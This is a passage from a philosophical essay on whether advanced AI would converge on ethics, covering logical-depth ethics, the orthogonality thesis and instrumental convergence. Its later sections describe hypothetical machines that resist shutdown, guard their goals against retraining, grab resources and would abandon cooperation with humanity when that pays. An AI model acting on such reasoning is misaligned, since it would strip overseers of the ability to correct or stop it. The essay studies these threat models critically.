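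Respecting one thing often means harming another. A dam floods a valley to supply a city with electricity, and an antibiotic kills billions of bacteria to save one patient. A presumption that everything deserves respect applies equally to both sides, so it can't settle these cases.

Of Brey's objections, the most interesting for the convergence claim is that information depends on the concepts of whoever interprets it. A botanist can learn from a tree's rings that it is fifty years old, but only because the botanist has the concepts of a tree, a ring and a year. A Martian with different concepts might find different information in the same trunk. Two minds could then both be sincerely devoted to protecting information and disagree about what to protect. Floridi avoids this problem by grounding information in differences that exist in the world before anyone interprets them. Brey found too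 little argument that such differences exist. Even if they do, a heap of ash contains many of them, so their presence alone would not show what to protect.

The computer scientist Pieter Adriaans also criticised Floridi's philosophy of information, from a mathematical standpoint. Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework*, compared him to someone who hopes to understand football through Newtonian physics alone. Physics limits what the players can do, but it doesn't explain the offside rule. Floridi argued that the mathematical theory of information is likewise necessary but not sufficient for a philosophy of information.

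This seems right as a point about meaning, but it leaves Floridi's ethics without a measure. Floridi doubted that calculation could ever do much to settle moral questions, and if two careful agents disagree about whether a change has increased entropy, his theory has no procedure for finding out who is right. Vidal and Delahaye set out to supply such a measure.

### Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth

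Vidal and Delahaye build their ethics on two ideas from computer science. Both apply to strings of zeros and ones, which can encode a description of any finite object.

Take a universal computer *U*, meaning one that can run any program, and write |*p*| for the length of a program *p* in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x* and stop:

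K(*x*) = min{ |*p*| : U(*p*) = *x* }

A different universal computer would give a different number, but the two numbers differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of the program that lets one computer simulate the other.

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, defined logical depth in 1988. Let T(*p*) be the number of steps that *p* takes to run, and let *s* be some number of bits. The depth of *x* at significance level *s* is

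D<sub>s</sub>(*x*) = min{ T(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| − K(*p*) < *s* }

In words, the depth of *x* is the running time of the fastest program that prints *x*, excluding any program that could itself be compressed by *s* bits or more. Vidal and Delahaye's simpler version counts only the shortest program. Bennett's version also allows slightly longer ones, because the shortest program might run for a billion years while another, one bit longer, finishes in a second. It would be strange to call an object deep if such a short program can produce it that quickly.

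The first of three example strings, each about a million bits long, is all zeros. A very short program can print it, so the string is simple. The program needs only the million or so steps it takes to write the digits, so the string is also shallow.

If the string records a million coin flips, there is almost certainly no short program for it, because there are far fewer short programs than million-digit strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. The best program contains the digits and prints them, which again takes about a million steps. The coin flips have nearly the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for their length, but they are as shallow as the zeros.

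The third string is the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with about 580,000 letters of DNA, or 1.16 million bits at two bits a letter. Ordinary compression software barely shortens it, as with a string of coin flips, but many of its genes are variants of one another, and they code for proteins that fold up and work together, which almost no random string would do. The shortest program for producing the genome probably describes an earlier organism and the process of mutation and selection that followed, with a list of the accidents along the way. Running that program would take a vast number of steps. A program that just quotes the genome is much faster, but if it is more than *s* bits longer than the shortest one, it doesn't count towards depth, and the genome is deep.

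This argument is plausible but unproven. Nobody has shown that any genome is deep, and nobody knows how many bits the history would save. Much of the history was also luck, and a mutation that could as easily have gone the other way makes the recipe longer without making the genome deeper.

### Why deep things are slow to make

Vidal and Delahaye base an argument for preservation on Bennett's slow growth law. Bennett proved that when a program chosen by coin flips runs on a string *x*, the output can be deeper than *x*, but is very unlikely to be deeper by much more than the program's running time. More exactly, if the depth of *x* is measured at a level *s*₁ and the depth of the output at a stricter level *s*₂, the chance that the second depth exceeds the first by more than the running time plus a small constant is less than 2<sup>−(*s*₂−*s*₁)</sup> times another constant. If *s*₂ is 50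 bits higher than *s*₁, this bound is about one in a million billion, ignoring the multiplying constant.

A quick program can't turn a shallow string into a deep one unless the program already contains the result of a long computation. Otherwise, a quick recipe for the shallow string, followed by the program, would be a quick recipe for the deep string, which therefore wouldn't be deep. Coin flips almost never produce a program that contains such a result.

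Vidal and Delahaye think that, even before any experiment, this law could have refuted spontaneous generation, the old belief that living things arise from lifeless matter within days. The law does not limit how fast deep things can be destroyed. A computer can overwrite a million digits of π with zeros in a moment, and a fire can destroy in one night a collection that a city built over centuries. Deep things can be lost quickly but are slow to replace, so if they are valuable, an agent that is unsure what to do with one should keep it.

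But the law limits the number of steps, and a faster computer takes more steps in a year. As agents become more powerful, some deep things become quick to rebuild. Vidal and Delahaye give the example of tables of prime numbers, which nineteenth-century mathematicians compiled laboriously and which were then worth preserving. A modern computer can regenerate the primes whenever someone wants them, so Vidal and Delahaye think it is now right to delete such tables and free the space.

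That is sensible advice about prime numbers, but it is worrying as a general pattern. It suggests that an agent has less reason to preserve any given object as the agent gets more powerful, which is nearly the reverse of the proportion claim. Living things have some protection, because evolution depends on accidents that would come out differently if it ran again, so nobody could rebuild a particular species that way. An agent would first need a record of the species. With a good enough record, it could make the species quickly, because copying a deep thing is one of the few fast ways to get another.

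### Three duties and a choice of totals

Vidal and Delahaye derive three duties: to preserve organised complexity, to augment it, and to "recursively promote" whatever preserves and augments it. A composer who writes a symphony adds organised complexity. Someone who records the symphony makes it less likely to vanish, someone who founds a music library helps many recordings survive, and someone who helps a government collect taxes for libraries helps less directly. The third duty also covers things that have little depth of their own, so even a simple device such as a library's burglar alarm deserves protection.

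Preservation can also mean keeping a function but not the old structure that performed it. For example, nobody needs to build Galileo's telescope now that better telescopes do its job. This reasoning is harmless when applied to telescopes, but an agent that believed it could do everything humans do better than they can might apply it to humans.

The duties don't specify how to define the total. Vidal and Delahaye list five quantities an agent could try to maximise, and these can differ sharply. Suppose the world consists of two identical libraries, each with a depth of 10 in some unit, and one burns down.

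| What the agent maximises | Before the fire | After the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of everything taken as one object | about 10 | 10 |
| Sum of the depths of the parts | 20 | 10 |
| Depth of the shallowest part | 10 | 0 |
| Depth of the deepest part | 10 | 10 |
| Product of the depths | 100 | 0 |

An agent could regard the fire as a catastrophe or as no loss. Vidal and Delahaye say that each goal has arguments in its favour, and leave the choice to applied ethics. They point out that any theory faces the same problem, as when utilitarians disagree over whether to maximise total or average happiness. But valuing depth can imply that a second happy person counts for nothing because the first is happy in the same way, a conclusion that a utilitarian who adds up happiness never reaches.

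### The problem of duplicates

On the first line of the table, the fire causes almost no loss because a program that prints one library needs only a few more bits, and a little more time, to print it twice. Deleting duplicates therefore seems harmless, which Vidal and Delahaye accept up to a point. They add that copies guard against accidents and let more people build on a work, so the duty of recursive promotion is often a reason to keep them. An agent that cares about equality between the parts would also want to keep them.

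Adding up the depths of the parts solves the problem, but it counts each copy in full. An agent could therefore do as much good by photocopying a book as by writing a new one, with far less effort.

None of this matters very much for books, but it could for minds. If a thousand copies of one conscious program were running, an agent that valued the depth of the whole could delete 999 of them and lose almost nothing it valued.

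An ethics that values depth may not protect ordinary people either, although no two are alike. Most of a person's depth comes from the evolution of the species, which everyone shares. On the very crude assumption that depth increases with years of history, a forty-year-old adds forty years of individual life to about four billion years of common ancestry, or one part in a hundred million. As long as other people survived to carry the shared part, one person's death would barely change the total.

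Vidal and Delahaye would resist this conclusion, since they treat each person as irreplaceable. But they admit that it isn't clear where an object's history begins, and ask whether a human being's should start at birth, at the parents' birth or at the origin of life. They rightly note that other theories have the same difficulty, but here the answer determines whether killing one person is a grave loss or a negligible one.

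Their defence of human equality has a similar gap. They concede that, on a strict reading of the theory, a genius is worth more than an average person, but they recommend equal rights anyway because equality suits democracy and makes society work better. This gives people who live in a democracy a reason to accept equality, but an agent that could run things efficiently without democracy would need a different reason.

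### Measurement, parasites and pain

No general procedure can compute logical depth. Vidal and Delahaye reply that Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable either, but people still use approximations of it, for instance to filter spam. They hope similar tools will be developed for logical depth.

Bennett's definition of depth also gives agents a reason to be slow to throw things away. An agent can sometimes establish that a string is deep, by finding that every fast program for it is longer than necessary. But it usually can't establish that a complicated string is shallow, because it would have to rule out every shorter program, including ones that nobody has thought of. What looks like noise might therefore turn out to have structure. No agent can keep everything, though, and two agents with the same values would keep different things if they used different methods of estimation.

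Depth also doesn't distinguish helpful things from harmful ones. A virus has a long evolutionary history, just as a songbird does. Vidal and Delahaye don't discuss viruses, but they do ask whether their theory must respect a murderer, who is as complex as anyone else. They answer that an agent has to consider all three duties and every level at once. The murderer threatens other people and the working of society, but execution would destroy another complex being, so the best solution is something like prison, which preserves both the murderer and society.

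The same reasoning gives a good answer for smallpox. The disease killed enormous numbers of people, each of them deep, so it was right to stop it from spreading. The remaining virus is confined to freezers in two laboratories, much as a dangerous person is confined to prison.

The guinea worm is a harder case. It can grow to about a metre long inside a person and comes out through the skin over days or weeks, causing burning pain. A health campaign to eradicate the worm has cut human cases from about 3.5 million a year in the 1980s to fewer than twenty a year recently. Because Vidal and Delahaye give extra weight to endangered species, each remaining worm should become more valuable as the campaign gets closer to success. The worm rarely kills anyone, so the main reason to eradicate it is the pain it causes.

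This theory does not treat pain as bad in itself. Vidal and Delahaye say that hurting people is bad because it makes them less effective and damages their structure. They explain that pleasure and pain evolved to keep complex organisms alive, and that happy people build more than stressed ones do. These are reasons to care about suffering only when it does damage. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient who is paralysed but awake and in pain, then gives a drug that removes the memory. If the patient heals perfectly, an agent that cared only about organised complexity would have no reason to object.

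Floridi has a similar problem. He lists torture among the great evils, but he holds that being and entropy are more fundamental than life and pain, so he has to explain the wrong of torture as a loss of form. Smart expects advanced AI to protect sentience as well as complexity, but neither of these theories would provide the protection of sentience.

Vidal and Delahaye write that if totalitarian societies turned out to be better at preserving and creating organised complexity at all levels, those societies "should be preferred". They believe that democracies do better because they are more supportive of diversity, art and science. They may well be right, but on this theory the case for freedom depends on whether democracies do in fact preserve and create more organised complexity.

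### Could adopt and will adopt

Any intelligent being could probably adopt the ethics that Vidal and Delahaye propose. Its central measure is based on computation, not human tastes, so a being from another galaxy could understand and apply it. That doesn't mean every such being would choose to. Any civilisation could measure its roads in metres, because the metre is defined by the speed of light, which is the same everywhere, but Americans know what a metre is and still use miles.

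Floridi draws the same distinction. In 1999 he described his laws as binding on all agents in all places at all times. He later explained that an ethics can apply to everyone even if some people are determined to reject it, as the Ku Klux Klan rejects human rights. He is right, but this also means that the universality of an ethics is no evidence of how many agents will live by it, and the convergence claim is about what agents will do.

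Vidal and Delahaye come closest to a prediction when they suggest that depth might describe what agents already value, and when they present a diagram of moral concern widening from the self to the group, to humanity and eventually to complexity in general as awareness grows. The diagram describes humans, and it doesn't explain why a mind with a different origin would follow the same path.

Such an explanation would have to account for Himma's distinction between valuing something for its own sake and owing it duties. People pursue happiness for its own sake, but they owe duties to each other rather than to happiness. A mind could likewise pursue knowledge for its own sake without feeling that it owed anything to the creatures and libraries that hold it. It could also accept all of Vidal and Delahaye's measurements without caring whether logically deep things exist, unless there are moral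 truths that motivate any mind intelligent enough to grasp them. Without such truths, it could even use the measurements to choose what to destroy.

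## Whether more intelligence changes what an agent ultimately wants

In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Immanuel Kant disagreed about whether reason can determine what someone should want. Hume thought people use reason to discover facts and work out how to achieve their ends, but the ends themselves come from desire. On his view, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger has a horrible preference but hasn't reasoned badly. Kant thought some ends are irrational in themselves, and that a fully rational being would act morally.

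In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered what this dispute means for machines that design ever more intelligent successors. If Hume was right, the successors could want anything, however intelligent they became. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an explosion of intelligence should also be an explosion of morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, and saw several ways Kant could be right without more intelligent machines being more moral. Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that includes morality, which a highly intelligent machine could lack. Intelligence might also change an agent's values without improving them. And a machine able to reject bad values through reasoning could also reject the values its makers gave it.

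### The three premises

If reason leads every mind to the same ends, it doesn't matter where a mind began, and the convergence claim follows. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists what has to be true for this to happen:

1. Moral realism: some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Cognitivism, in Häggström's sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what those truths are.
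3. Internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Any of the three could fail. There might be moral truths that nobody can discover, just as nobody can discover how many leaves an oak had on a summer day in 1400. Or an agent might know the truth and ignore it, like a tobacco executive who knows that selling cigarettes is wrong but keeps selling them.

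The premises are more plausible than this may make them sound. People in different civilisations discovered the same mathematics without wanting it to be true, and a moral realist can hold that ethics is similar. Some preferences also seem irrational even when they involve no factual mistake. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. If that preference is irrational, perhaps a preference for paperclips over people is too. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

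Philosophers are divided about the premises. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and Chalmers, 56 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 35 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The survey also used a weaker version of internalism than Häggström's, requiring only that a moral judgement bring some motivation. To change the behaviour of a machine that wants paperclips, the motivation would have to outweigh that desire. If each of the three premises had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be one in eight. Häggström is sceptical that they all hold but doesn't rule it out, and concludes that this possibility makes a catastrophe less likely without removing the risk.

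### Why an agent would usually keep its goals

Almost any mother would refuse a drug that would make her stop loving her daughter and love collecting stamps instead. She would refuse even though she would be just as happy afterwards, and perhaps happier, since she would no longer worry about her daughter getting ill. Her reason would be that she judges the drug by what she cares about now, which is her daughter, and not that she had failed to think hard enough.

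Häggström applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone asks it to consider protecting ecosystems instead, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each. Switching would result in fewer, so it declines. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and counts it among the instrumental goals that very different agents would share. A 2015 Oxford University Press blog post goes further and describes unwillingness to change one's desires as a popular requirement of rationality.

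The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal must always have been to make paperclips only until something worthier came along. He admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which the Tall Order would rule out.

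Even if Hume was right, an agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that can read the paperclip maker's code. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker rewrites its own goal, and promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. Changing its goal would lead to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker changes it. (If it had adopted a policy of never giving in to blackmail, it might refuse, since such a policy discourages threats.) Bostrom points out that an agent whose goals others can inspect may gain partners by adopting more trustworthy ones. He adds that an agent may have wishes about its own goals, as a selfish person may wish to be kinder.

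The argument also covers only changes the agent chooses. A machine's goals could still change if it made a mistake while rewriting itself, or if its engineers retrained it before it could resist. And the argument assumes that the agent has a definite final goal, which most people don't. Häggström regards human flexibility about goals as a kind of confusion. He may be right, but people do sometimes revise what they live for, and they are the only general intelligences anyone has observed over whole lifetimes.

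The argument counts against the convergence claim for agents that do have definite goals. Agents that start with different goals will mostly try to keep them, and greater intelligence will make them better at it. The same argument is reassuring about an agent that starts out kind, because it will mostly try to stay kind.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control. People have this kind of intelligence, and it includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. But they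 find the second premise plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow if the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, and Müller and Cannon think one of the premises is false if both use it in the same sense.

A program that plays Go better than any human is harmless as long as it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of all this could not also realise that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". People can do this. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

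Häggström replies that a superintelligent Go player could consider the idea that some things matter more than Go, but whether it would believe the idea depends on whether the idea is true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about Go, "matters more" just means "leads to more wins".

That last step is too quick, because it assumes that nothing matters except relative to someone's goals, which a moral realist denies. But the machine could accept the realist's sense of "matter", agree that human lives matter more than Go, and still carry on. A historian of religion may understand a monastic rule better than the monks do without following it. Müller and Cannon doubt both that moral insight can exist without moral motivation and that a machine without motivation would be dangerous. However,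 a machine that lacks moral motivation could still have many other motivations.

Müller and Cannon therefore still need internalism. They do show that anyone who predicts a machine that can rethink everything except its final goal must explain why it would stop there. The standard explanation is the argument about keeping goals, which is good for a machine whose final goal is definite but much less convincing for one that is still working out its goal.

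### Learning a complicated goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues for convergence in that second kind of machine, without assuming any moral truths that motivate by themselves. Petersen points out that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. The goal doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left for it to hold. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its own final goal.

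A machine can't learn a new final goal without some standard of correctness, because the change would be arbitrary. But if it corrects its goal by a further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma and proposes to escape it by using coherence as the standard. A machine can adjust its beliefs and goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed, and Petersen thinks this aim is too formal to count as a goal. People seem to do something similar when they want a good life and gradually work out what that would be.

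An agent can have perfectly coherent goals and still be immoral, like the Caligula described by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen therefore adds an argument about identity. Software isn't tied to one body, so an earlier machine is linked to a later one mainly by the goals they share. Bostrom calls a series linked in this way a teleological thread. A machine designs its successors to pursue its goals, and Petersen argues that it should likewise see itself as the successor of the people who designed it to pursue theirs. The designers of a paperclip-making machine, for example, wanted paperclips that someone could use. Those designers belong to threads that run through other people, with no sharp boundaries between them. The machine would therefore end up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this search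 plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

If this argument worked, it would support the scope claim as well as the convergence claim, since the machine would take account of the goals of all creatures. But the step from successors to predecessors is weak. Many people hope their grandchildren will share their values, but few feel bound by the values of their great-grandparents. The machine might study its designers to find out what they meant by "paperclip" and ignore what their neighbours want. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't help the argument much either, since noon is clearly day even though there is no sharp boundary between day and night.

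Petersen gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He also accepts that his argument would not apply to a machine whose goal was simple enough to write out exactly.

Morari (2026) argues in *Intelligence Entails Ethics* that a machine able to reshape the world would need an accurate model of it, including of the machine itself, and would therefore see that it depends on the systems around it. Morari concludes that the machine would care about the integrity of those systems, and calls this ethics. But a farmer who looks after the soil to protect next year's harvest also understands this kind of dependence, and it doesn't give the farmer a new final goal. The farmer might still pave the field if someone offered enough money for a car park. A machine may also depend on sunlight and metals without depending on people.

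### Which minds are possible

The words "more or less" in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent could still have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or be highly intelligent without ever forming them.

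Human history offers some support for the view that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent ultimately wants. At Nuremberg, the prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the leading Nazi defendants, and all of those he tested scored above average. A Kantian can reply that none of them was intelligent enough for reason to change their goals, so this evidence can't settle what happens far above the human range.

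In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford, asked how one might build a counterexample to convergence. In theory, this is easy. Take a system that predicts what would happen after each possible action, and attach a rule that picks the action leading to the most paperclips. The same predictor would work with a rule that picks the action that cures the most disease. Idealised designs of this sort need impossible amounts of computing power, so Armstrong also considered machines that someone could build. If intelligence restricted which goals these machines could have, there would have to be some goal that no efficient machine could pursue. A society that badly wanted to build a machine with that goal would have to fail, even with vast resources and a million years. No rewards could train one, and no environment could cause one to evolve. The society couldn't pursue the goal effectively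 itself, because it would then be an intelligent system with that goal.

This seems to me the best argument in the whole debate about possible minds.

A convinced Kantian can only reply that a predictor good enough to understand morality would start to care about it and override the rule. That is hard to believe of a system that only makes forecasts. Oxford University Press's post adds that Kantian convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine could be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without having any of these.

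*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible but then rely on the stronger claim that one is likely.

### Where human kindness came from

We can estimate what is likely by asking how humans became kind and whether machines will go through anything similar. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) start with the wince you feel when someone drops a rock on their toe. They argue that our ancestors needed to predict other members of their group, whose brains were much like their own. The easiest way was to imagine being the other person, and in doing so they felt some of the imagined pain themselves. An AI starts out with nothing like a human brain, so it can't use this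 shortcut and has to learn about people from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting it to feel empathy to expecting a robot arm to contain blood.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that cultural accidents also shaped human values. Christians who believed that God made all people equal played a large part in ending most slavery, and it is not obvious that humanity would have ended it otherwise. They would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders.

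Some evidence suggests that kindness is less of a fluke than this. Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar reported in 2010 that ravens approach and preen companions that have just lost a fight, although the last common ancestor of ravens and primates lived more than 300 million years ago. In China, Mozi argued for impartial concern for everyone about four centuries before Christianity. But ravens and people both live in groups and need allies. These cases suggest that social animals may converge on some kindness, but they are weak evidence about a machine with a different history.

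### Which values would survive self-modification

A machine that repeatedly rewrites itself might lose the values it began with. Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's final goal as a point on a map, which may move as the agent reflects and changes itself. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle at nearly any point. If the Tall Order is right, every goal ends up at the same point. There could also be a moderate number of points where goals settle, each attracting the goals that start nearby. Designers would then need to start the machine near a good one.

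In the essay *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, AI researcher Goertzel (2004) tries to guess which values are attractors, meaning patterns that tend to arise from many different starting points and then persist. He thinks a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" is unlikely to survive repeated rewriting, and that human moral feeling as a whole is too messy to survive either. He gives an abstract principle a better chance, and proposes maximising happiness, growth and choice, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He also expects moderate compassion to be an attractor, because beings that need one another's help do better if they are kind.

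Goertzel had no experiments to support this, and described it as an intuition that future work on self-modifying systems would test. One reason to doubt it is that a machine that deliberately protects its final goal can protect a specific rule as well as an abstract one. Abstract principles may also seem durable only because so many kinds of behaviour satisfy them. Durability doesn't favour good values either, since Goertzel thinks a lust for power would probably survive too, though he expects few machines to start close enough to that attractor to fall into it.

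Goertzel's proposal also bears on the content claim. When a reader of an early draft pointed out that he had left out the preservation of what already exists, he replied that he didn't consider this a primary value, and named it Nostalgia. He hopes the universe is big enough for old patterns and new ones, but if it ever filled up, he would choose growth. Even if every advanced mind settled on his principle, they would put creating new things first and protect old ones only when someone wanted them or there was room to spare.

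### Values and knowledge in language models

Language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text, differ from the machines Bostrom and Goertzel imagined. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they learn values and knowledge together.

Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, first explains values in animals. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The taste is a value because it marks the berry as bad, and it is also a prediction that eating the berry will make the animal ill. Evolution produced thousands of these mechanisms, which together direct an animal's attention, so Heylighen calls values "relevance filters".

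An intelligent agent needs such filters because it can't examine everything. Heylighen calls this the frame problem. A chess game has about 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. Language models avoid searching through all the possibilities by directly producing continuations that are plausible given the human writing they learned from. Because people mostly write things their readers would find acceptable, plausible continuations tend to be decent as well as relevant. Heylighen says there is zero probability that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory will suggest using human flesh.

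Heylighen then argues that a machine with a single goal and no other values would be helpless, because no computer could finish working out how to remove every obstacle to that goal. A machine that makes paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, meteorites, nesting birds and endless other obstacles, along with all the ways its solutions might interfere with one another.

The frame problem is real, but it shows that an agent needs a sense of what is relevant, not that it needs good values or several final goals. Chess programs face the same 10<sup>88</sup> sequences and easily beat every human, although they are built only to win. They learn which positions look promising and use that knowledge to serve that one goal. Heylighen objects that such shortcuts work only in narrow fields, but a language model has learned shortcuts for a huge range of fields, and someone with bad intentions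 can use them. A dangerous agent also doesn't have to remove every obstacle, just as a burglar only has to deal with the alarm, the lock and the dog.

The text used to train language models also includes crime novels, propaganda and swindlers' letters, so a model that can predict what an honest adviser would write next can do the same for a swindler. Which of them it imitates depends on the prompt and on later training, which can change a model's values while leaving most of its knowledge intact. Heylighen himself says that developers need guardrails to stop models from helping people build bombs, which would be unnecessary if knowledge always came with good values.

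Heylighen's argument is evidence about which minds are likely, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which minds are possible. A machine trained on human writing starts out much closer to human values than one picked at random from all possible minds, which is easy to forget when reading Bostrom's examples of machines that count sand grains. Heylighen also warns that AI systems that copied themselves and competed for electricity could evolve values that conflict with ours. Such systems would be both intelligent and hostile, so they are a possible exception to his own view.

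That is good news for people, but it is weak evidence for the convergence claim, which concerns agents with different origins. Language models from different companies have all learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement doesn't show that what they learned is right or that agents with other origins would agree. A better test would be a machine that had never learned from human writing.

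### What convergence would leave open

If the three premises are all true, and every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers the moral truth and acts on it, then the convergence claim is true. The proportion claim could still be false, because "sufficiently intelligent" might mark a threshold. Agents below the threshold might show no moral improvement as they became more capable, then change suddenly when they crossed it.

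The content claim would depend on what the moral truth turned out to be, and the main candidates would require advanced agents to protect very different things.

| If the moral truth is that | Advanced agents would protect | They might destroy |
|---|---|---|
| only pleasure and suffering matter | pleasant experiences | forests, archives and people, if the same matter could hold more pleasure |
| rational beings deserve respect | people and other reasoning agents | species and records that no rational being wants |
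| every creature's goals deserve weight | whatever enough creatures want to keep | whatever hardly anyone wants |
| happiness, growth and choice matter | free choice and the creation of new patterns | old patterns, once space runs out |
| organised complexity matters | structures that took a long time to build | duplicates |

Only the last row makes protecting information a final goal, and the argument from reason supports that row no more than the others. Someone could accept everything Kant said about rationality without holding any view about logical depth.

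The first row would be the worst for humans. Häggström recounts Bostrom's argument that if pleasure were the only thing of value, a superintelligent machine would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement for that. Bostrom suggested that people choosing such a machine's goals could compromise by letting it convert almost the whole accessible universe but keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals. A machine that had discovered this moral truth for itself, and couldn't help acting on it, would have no reason to leave us the galaxy.

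## Whether widely useful goals lead to restraint or to seizing power

The most worrying form of the instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals might all seek as much matter and energy as they could get. They would not need to discover a moral truth to converge in this way, because matter and energy help with almost any large project.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates them with a robot built only to play chess. The robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because a robot that is off plays no chess. It would also try to copy itself and take other people's resources, because both would let it play more chess.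 Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", although nobody would have programmed it to be greedy or to fear death.

Bostrom later argued for five shared goals, which come first in the table. The last two are Omohundro's.

| Shared goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy or successor would do the work as well |
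| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work for something else | Partners would trust it more if its goals were different |
| Thinking better and knowing more | Better decisions succeed more often | Learning costs more than it gains, or good advice is available |
| Better technology | The same materials yield more of what the agent wants | Development costs too much |
| More resources | Matter, energy, space and time serve almost any project | Rivals already hold them |
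| Understanding itself and stating its goals clearly | It can improve itself without changing its purpose by accident | It never modifies itself |
| Protecting its measure of success | A corrupted score would no longer track what it wants | The score is all it wants |

Bostrom mentions one exception, the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

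Even a machine with a modest goal might still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again, then build better instruments and recount. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would keep acquiring resources if doing so had no drawback and no other action served its goal better.

### Where the two convergence theses part

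Bostrom and Smart both predict that agents with different origins will come to behave alike. Both also expect this tendency to strengthen with ability, since Bostrom thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. Bostrom's agents would also have reasons to protect some information, because they would try to prevent changes to their final goals and would value knowledge that helped them make better decisions.

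One of Omohundro's examples makes it clear that the information an agent protects here is its own. An agent that loves books might acquire the goal of burning them, through a software fault or an arsonist's suggestion, so it has a strong reason to protect the part of itself that records its love of books. It would probably guard that record more carefully than any single book, since losing the goal could lead to the loss of all its books. This is good for libraries because the agent happens to love books, but an agent that loved burning them would guard its own goal just as carefully.

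So the two theses differ on the scope claim. Nothing in the table gives an agent a reason to protect anyone else's goals or knowledge, except where they are useful to it. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π might use someone else's archive as a source of good algorithms, or it might wipe the disks and reuse them. Bostrom points out that people could be threats to such a machine and are certainly made of matter it could use.

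Widely useful goals can also favour restraint. A machine that relies on people for its electricity has a reason to keep them alive, and a machine surrounded by equals has a reason to avoid a damaging fight. It is less clear whether it would also deal fairly with the weak. Bostrom accepts that someone might create conditions in which a machine built to calculate digits of π could best do so by promoting human welfare. But if it ever expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would stop cooperating at once.

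### Counting the goals that favour power

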